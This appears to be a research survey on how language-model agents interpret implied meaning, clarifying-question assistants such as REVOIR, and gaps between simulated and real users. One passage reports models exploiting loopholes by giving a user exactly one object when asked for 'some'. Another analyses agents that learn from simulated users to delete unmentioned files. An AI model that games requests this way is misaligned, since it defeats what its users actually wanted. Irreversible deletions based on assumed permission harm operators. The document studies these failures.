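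Thinking doesn't shift every developer's models in the same direction. It made DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash more likely to infer "not all", by 8.9 and 16.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 21.2 points more likely to infer it when the question had a yes/no format, but 5.1 points less likely when there were three options.

Training also affects how models read. Kou and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-3 without any thinking at several stages of training. Its rate of "not all" readings fell from 76% to 40% after its developers trained it on examples of written reasoning. Instructions did little to reverse the effect of thinking. The best prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on one set of "some" and "or" items from 1.2% to 3.5%, while taking its answer after the first 128 tokens raised it to 20.5%. The prompt's small effect is consistent with those of the builder's prompts. A designer can't assume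 that adding "consider what the user meant" to an agent's instructions will change how it reads.

### Where models infer too much

Most of these errors are under-reading, but most of the tests contain a real implicature that the model can miss and give it few chances to invent one. Kou and colleagues also included items where the literal answer was correct. Qwen3-8B with thinking got 88% of them right, so it over-read at most about one in eight, far less often than it under-read "some" and "or".

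Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested over-reading in another way, by having the speaker take back an implicature. For example, Aya might add that Cai must have found somebody by now, so Bo should no longer be confident that his help is needed. Models were worse than people at lowering their belief in what had been implied, especially in natural conversations. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implied belief, strong models such as Qwen 3 32B Thinking did not match human accuracy. An agent with this weakness might keep protecting a folder after the operator has explained that it no longer matters.

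There is also slight evidence that models treat "only" too rigidly. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that people's ratings of sentences with "only" averaged 4.31, while the model gave the maximum of 5 every time. This result covers one model and one kind of rating, and doesn't show that the model would trust an operator's "only contracts and payroll" too much.

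A model may also read literally because doing so serves another goal. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes a test in which a model is told to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asks for "some" of them. In some cases, some models handed over exactly one, which fits the user's words but defeats the purpose of the request. Such a model may understand the request, so a better model of the replier wouldn't help. It also doesn't share the user's payoff, which Milli and Dragan's theorem requires.

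Whether under-reading is a cautious error depends on what the operator was asked. If the operator answers "You can delete some of the log folders" and the agent doesn't infer "not all", it may take the reply as compatible with deleting every one. If the answer is "I need some of the log folders", an agent that misses the same inference will be less sure that any of them can go, and will probably delete less.

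## How clarifying assistants model the user's reply

Telling a language model to read literally or pragmatically had little effect on how it interpreted messages. Another approach is to build the Bayesian calculation around the model, so that the model handles individual steps and an ordinary program combines the results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this with REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), an assistant that decides at each turn whether to ask the user a question or act on the information it already has. To judge whether a question is worth asking, REVOIR has to predict the answer, so it needs a replier model before the user replies.

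### The ask-or-act loop

Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" They could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. REVOIR handles such a question in four steps:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as the agent's belief.
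2. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question and each candidate intent, it plays a user with that intent and writes an answer, which makes 25 simulated answers.
3. After each simulated answer, the model scores the candidate intents again, drafts the response it would now give, and estimates how well that response would serve each intent.
4. The program averages these estimates to get a value for each question, subtracts the costs, and compares the best question with responding immediately. It chooses whichever has the higher value.

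Write *b* for the current belief, θ for a candidate intent and *b′* for the belief after a reply. The value of asking is

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{\text{reply}} P(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}, \theta)\; V_{\text{act}}(b') \;-\; \text{costs}$$

where *V*<sub>act</sub> is what the agent expects to earn by acting on a given belief. The *value of information* is the improvement in a decision that the agent can expect from hearing the answer first, which here is the double sum minus *V*<sub>act</sub>(*b*). A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however much the agent would learn. The costs depend on length. Users set how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and only words beyond that limit count against a question.

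In the storage example, the agent's model of the replier affects whether it asks at all. By the earlier payoffs for *L* = 5, "What must I not delete?" is worth 0 to an agent that expects a literal operator and 2/9 to one that expects a pedagogic operator, while acting without asking earns 0. So if asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, only the second agent will ask. If the operator is actually literal, that agent should not have asked. "Are the backups protected?" is worth 1/2 to either agent, since half the operators will say no, which lets the agent free the space.

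### Where the replier model enters

The formula uses the replier model explicitly as P(reply | question, θ), to predict the answer, and again inside *b′*, because the agent needs the same probabilities to update on the answer. The paper's equations use one replier model for both prediction and updating, but the program uses two separate prompts that describe different repliers.

The forecasting prompt for ambiguous questions has the model play a "brilliant laconic user" who packs "the maximum relevant information into the fewest words". This user is close to a pedagogic replier, although the prompt doesn't have the model consider how the assistant will interpret the answer. The model writes only one answer per candidate intent, always in the most likely wording, so REVOIR can't represent an operator who mentions the backups two times in three.

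In REVOIR's updating prompt, the language model scores how consistent the user's replies are with each candidate intent, from 0 (a reply contradicts the intent) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (strongly consistent). In the storage example, "the database" is consistent with both intents. If the model gives both a 10, each intent keeps a probability of 1/2, as it would if the agent took the words at face value. The literal reading would require scores in a ratio of 3 to 1, and the pedagogic reading a ratio of 9 to 1. However, the prompt also includes an instruction to check whether a reply matches what someone with that intent would say, which could lead the model to notice an omission. REVOIR's choice of reading is therefore implicit and depends on how the language model interprets "consistent".

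The scale also limits how much an answer can shift the belief, and only a contradiction can rule out a candidate. If a reply strongly fits one of the five candidates and is neutral about the other four, simple rescaling gives the favoured candidate a probability of 10/30, or one third.

Together, the prompts suggest an agent that expects informative answers but interprets replies cautiously. It might expect an operator who wants only the database protected to say "only the database", and so value the question at 1/2. If the operator just says "the database" and both intents score 10, the agent has learned nothing and may ask again. The wrong prediction then leads to another question, whereas a pedagogic reading of the same reply could lead to the loss of the backups.

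### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and knows which meaning is intended. It is instructed to answer in one sentence from the background it has, or to say that the assistant's question is irrelevant. A language model then scores the correctness of the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1.

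In one version of the task, the assistant's first answer is final, while in the other the user can correct it and the assistant can try again. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REIGN maximises the reduction in uncertainty instead of the expected reward. Both REVOIR and REIGN limit the assistant to 100 words and the user to 50. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action.

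| Method | Questions, first answer final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, vote among 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Model shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

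Plain ReAct is slightly more accurate than REVOIR here but asks about twice as many questions. With higher word limits, REVOIR reaches 0.553 when the first answer is final. This is still below the best ReAct vote, which uses more than three times as much text. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beats every version of ReAct on correctness. More reasoning didn't close this gap for GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct, since it asked very few questions above the "low" setting.

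An answer can also score well on this task by covering several meanings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed some reasoning, answered directly in this way and scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. For example, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. An agent can't do the same when it has to choose between incompatible actions, such as keeping or deleting the backups.

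REVOIR also includes user corrections in its model. It sets the probability of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the leading intent, so an agent that is 60% sure of the intent expects a correction 40% of the time. Answering sooner is therefore worthwhile if a correction takes little effort. The absence of a correction also becomes a kind of reply, but it suggests the answer was right only if the user would have noticed a mistake.

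### Household preferences

The second test uses ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. ADAPT's simulated user is openly pedagogic, since its prompt begins by describing it as teaching a household robot. REVOIR's forecasting prompt for this task begins the same way, so the agent correctly expects a pedagogic user.

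The updating prompts call for more cautious inferences. One version of REVOIR scores each possible preference separately, and a score of 5 means that the conversation is uninformative about that preference. If the user describes how they like their eggs and says nothing about coffee, the scorer isn't told to conclude that they don't care about coffee. This resembles the safer of the two mismatches in Milli and Dragan's theorem, in which the human is teaching but the reader doesn't assume so.

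All the methods below use Llama-3.1-70B, and all figures except REVOIR's come from the original ADAPT study. "Examples" means that REVOIR's prompts include the true preferences of some users. In the "familiar" column, those users include the person being served, so the last column is the fairer test.

| Method | Questions | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users |
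|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 2.3–2.4 | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 9.5–9.8 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always asks | 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, no examples | 2.0–2.3 | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 2.0–2.2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 2.0–2.1 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
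| Told the preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

With two questions and no examples, REVOIR does about as well as an assistant that asks 22. But its performance depends heavily on how it represents its belief. When it scores whole sets of preferences without examples, it does no better than ReAct, even though it still calculates the value of information. Adding examples gains several more points by improving its prior over what people tend to want, not its reading of replies.

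For this task, REVOIR prompts the model to avoid yes/no questions and prefer open ones. This works well when the user is trying to teach, since one open question can bring out several preferences. But the result then depends heavily on who replies, and two open questions to a hurried person might yield much less.

### "Just go with your best guess"

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a user whose behavior its internal model doesn't account for. In the question-answering task, they made the simulated user give a dismissive reply with probability 0.2 whenever the assistant asked for clarification. The four possible dismissive replies included "Just go with your best guess" and "I don't remember exactly."

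With both Llama models, REVOIR still had the highest correctness of the methods tested when the first answer was final. When users could correct the assistant, REVOIR was the most accurate method with the larger model. With the smaller model, its correctness was within 0.004 of REIGN's, and it asked about half as many questions. The researchers then raised the probability of a dismissive reply in steps up to 0.9, using the smaller model. REVOIR and REIGN remained accurate, while the ReAct methods became noticeably less accurate.

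The storage example can show the difference between literal and pedagogic readings of these replies, though the paper doesn't compare them. Suppose the agent assigns probability 3/4 to intent A, under which the backups can be deleted. It asks whether to keep them, and the operator says, "Just go with your best guess." If the operator is equally likely to say this under either intent, the reply's likelihood cancels out in Bayes' rule and the belief stays at 3/4. This is the case for a literal replier who picks evenly between a straight answer and the dismissal.

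A pedagogic replier would be more willing to leave a good guess alone than a bad one. Under intent A, a straight answer would give a literal reader a belief of 1 in the truth and the dismissal would give 3/4, so this replier dismisses the question with probability 3/7. Under intent B, the beliefs are 1 and 1/4, so the probability is 1/5. The pedagogic reading is therefore

$$P(A \mid \text{"best guess"}) = \frac{\tfrac34 \times \tfrac37}{\tfrac34 \times \tfrac37 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac15} = \frac{45}{52} \approx 0.87$$

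That is above the threshold of 5/6 for deleting the backups at *L* = 5, so the pedagogic reader would delete them because of a reply that contains no information about them. If the operator wasn't paying attention, the true probability is still 3/4, and deleting loses 1/2 on average.

A third reading treats the reply as permission to decide. An operator who says "go with your best guess" may be accepting the risk of a mistake. That would change how much a wrong deletion matters to the operator, but not how likely the deletion is to be wrong. In either case, the agent shouldn't record the reply as evidence about the backups.

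REVOIR's scorer probably handles dismissive replies well because they are obviously uninformative. They fit every candidate intent equally well, so the agent's belief barely changes and it has only wasted a question. A plausible but incomplete answer would be a harder test, since the agent would have to recognise that something might be missing. The task also limits how much dismissive replies can lower the score. With the smaller model, answering without asking any questions scores 0.495, only about 0.04 below REVOIR's usual score at these word limits. The assistant may also ask up to ten questions, so even when 90% of replies are dismissive, asking all ten would give it a 65% chance of at least one real answer.

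### What people checked

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test REVOIR with real users, which they call an important next step. Instead, they asked nine people from their university to read logged conversations and judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. After the researchers removed duplicates and one tied case, these judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases (81%).

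This figure is less impressive than it looks, because people accepted most answers. A simulated user that accepted everything would have agreed with them in 74 cases. When the simulated user rejected an answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. The paper attributes six of the simulated user's stricter decisions to answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real people might have let those mistakes pass, so an assistant that relies on corrections could receive fewer than it predicts.

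The check also covers only how users judge finished answers. The readers didn't write replies to the assistant's questions, so their agreement doesn't show whether real replies would be as complete as the simulated ones.

### Noisy answers in Battleship

A replier model can also be a single number. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied a cooperative version of Battleship. A *Captain* tries to hit ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board and may ask up to 15 questions. A *Spotter* sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no.

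Their Captain assumes that the Spotter gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whatever the truth is. After each answer, it updates its belief in every possible board:

$$b'(\text{board}) \;\propto\; b(\text{board}) \times \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if the answer is correct for that board} \\ \varepsilon & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

This replier answers literally but sometimes makes mistakes. With ε = 0.1, the value used in the games, one answer changes even odds to 9 to 1, and a second, independent answer pointing the same way changes them to 81 to 1. No answer rules out a board completely. Because the Spotter can only say yes or no, most questions are closed in the sense used earlier.

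Errors matter even for such questions. If the storage agent asks "Are the backups protected?" and the user answers "no", an error rate of 10% leaves the agent 90% sure that it can delete them. That is enough at *L* = 5, but at *L* = 10 it needs to be about 91% sure, so it should check again, whereas an agent that assumed no errors would delete the backups.

To measure how often people answer incorrectly, Grand and colleagues had 42 people play 126 games in pairs. The human Spotters were right 92.5% of the time on the 931 questions whose correct answer the researchers could agree on. The Spotters could see the board and had a bonus at stake, and the figure excludes questions the researchers themselves found unclear.

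The researchers gave the same questions to 15 language models, whose accuracy ranged from 52.5%, little better than chance, to 92.8%. Having the models reason and write a short program to work out each answer raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average. People scored 92.8% on questions that didn't depend on the earlier conversation and 91.9% on those that did, while GPT-4o fell from 72.8% to 60.4%. A simulated user built on such a model would make mistakes that people don't, especially when a question refers to something said earlier.

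GPT-5 played the Spotter in the full games, and ε came from its accuracy. Choosing more informative questions barely improved the weaker Captains' shooting. Choosing moves by Bayes' rule helped more reliably, because it made the Captain use the answers it already had. Combining Bayesian questions, moves and timing raised Llama-4-Scout's targeting score from 0.37 to 0.76 out of 1.

Grand and colleagues don't model pragmatic behaviour, such as a Spotter who answers a vague question in the way that will help most. They suggest estimating the error rate, ε, for each Spotter instead of using a fixed value. A single error rate still couldn't describe the omissions in an operator's list, since leaving out a folder isn't a wrong answer.

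### How simulated users differ from real ones

Language models played the users in REVOIR, as they do in many other tests of assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well such simulations match people. They recruited 451 people online to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout.

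The simulated customers were more cooperative than the human ones and gave more information early on. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". Asked later which order he meant, he typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

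These differences affected the assistant's success rate. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues also combined conversation style, ratings and task outcomes into a similarity score out of 100. People scored 92.7 compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

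Prompting didn't easily fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of its words in the first two turns fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the 32% for people. But it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

Other studies report similar results, with some exceptions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports politeness markers in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns, but finds that the two groups have similar numbers of turns and words per turn. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), a researcher practising interviews said that simulated answers often "covered everything", whereas real ones come "bit by bit". *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive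 Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that called a set of images "perfect" when the workspace contained no image files.

The best counter-evidence comes from programming. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared coding assistants' conversations with real users to their conversations with simulated ones. They picked the simulated user as real in 46% of 312 judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing. But a simulated user can sound real and still say more than a real user would, because someone reading the transcript doesn't know what else the user could have said.

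Zhou and colleagues' participants were also role-playing from written instructions that gave the customer's goal and details, so they may have given fuller answers than someone with a real problem. The study covers customer service in mostly American English, and its results may not apply to operators who work with the same agent every day.

### Training on over-helpful replies

An assistant trained on simulated conversations can acquire a model of how users reply that nobody wrote down. Training rewards the responses that work best with the simulated user. If that user nearly always mentions everything relevant, the assistant will learn to treat silence as permission, because doing so earns a high reward.

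Return to the agent at *L* = 5 with even odds on whether the backups matter, and let *q* again be the probability that an operator who wants them kept doesn't mention them. Deleting after such a reply earns, on average over all operators,

$$\tfrac12 - 5 \times \tfrac12 \times q$$

This is positive whenever *q* is below 0.2. Suppose the simulated user forgets the backups one time in 50. Deleting then earns 0.45 during training, and the agent learns to do it every time. If real operators leave them out 34% of the time, the earlier figure for a usually careful operator, the same habit loses 0.35. The agent has learned the right response to the simulated user, but real operators behave differently, as in the worst pairing in Milli and Dragan's theorem.

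Testing the agent with the same simulated user won't reveal the problem, because the test replies will be as complete as the training replies. The agent may even look better than one that asks a second question, since this user's first reply makes the second question unnecessary. The designers may have caused this unintentionally, just by telling a language model to play a helpful user.

Reflection-DPO, the trained method in REVOIR's comparisons, uses simulated replies in training. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version for ambiguous questions, a program keeps a question as a good example if the simulated user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer enough. The assistant therefore learns which questions work on the simulated user. A person could reply "not sure" to a question that a language model answers completely, but the person's reply would never appear in the training data.

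REVOIR avoids this kind of training, but it still relies on a language model's predictions of how people answer, which may come partly from similar conversations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people and that role-played characters reveal things they shouldn't know.

No result here shows that an assistant has learned a pedagogic reading in this way. Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated users behave, not what assistants trained on them conclude from an omission. The effect might also be small for models that tend to miss implied meanings. Assistants can still learn useful habits from imperfect simulations. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), some of what an assistant learned from simulated, impatient users carried over to people. But the people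 answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, an effect the simulation of impatience hadn't been designed to capture.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines more broadly how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's later work with people. To test for a pedagogic assumption in particular, a developer could remove relevant items from simulated replies at a known rate and see how the assistant responds. If the assistant deletes unmentioned files just as readily when users forget one item in three as when they forget one in fifty, it is ignoring the omission rate. The developer would then need real operators' replies to learn which rate to train for.
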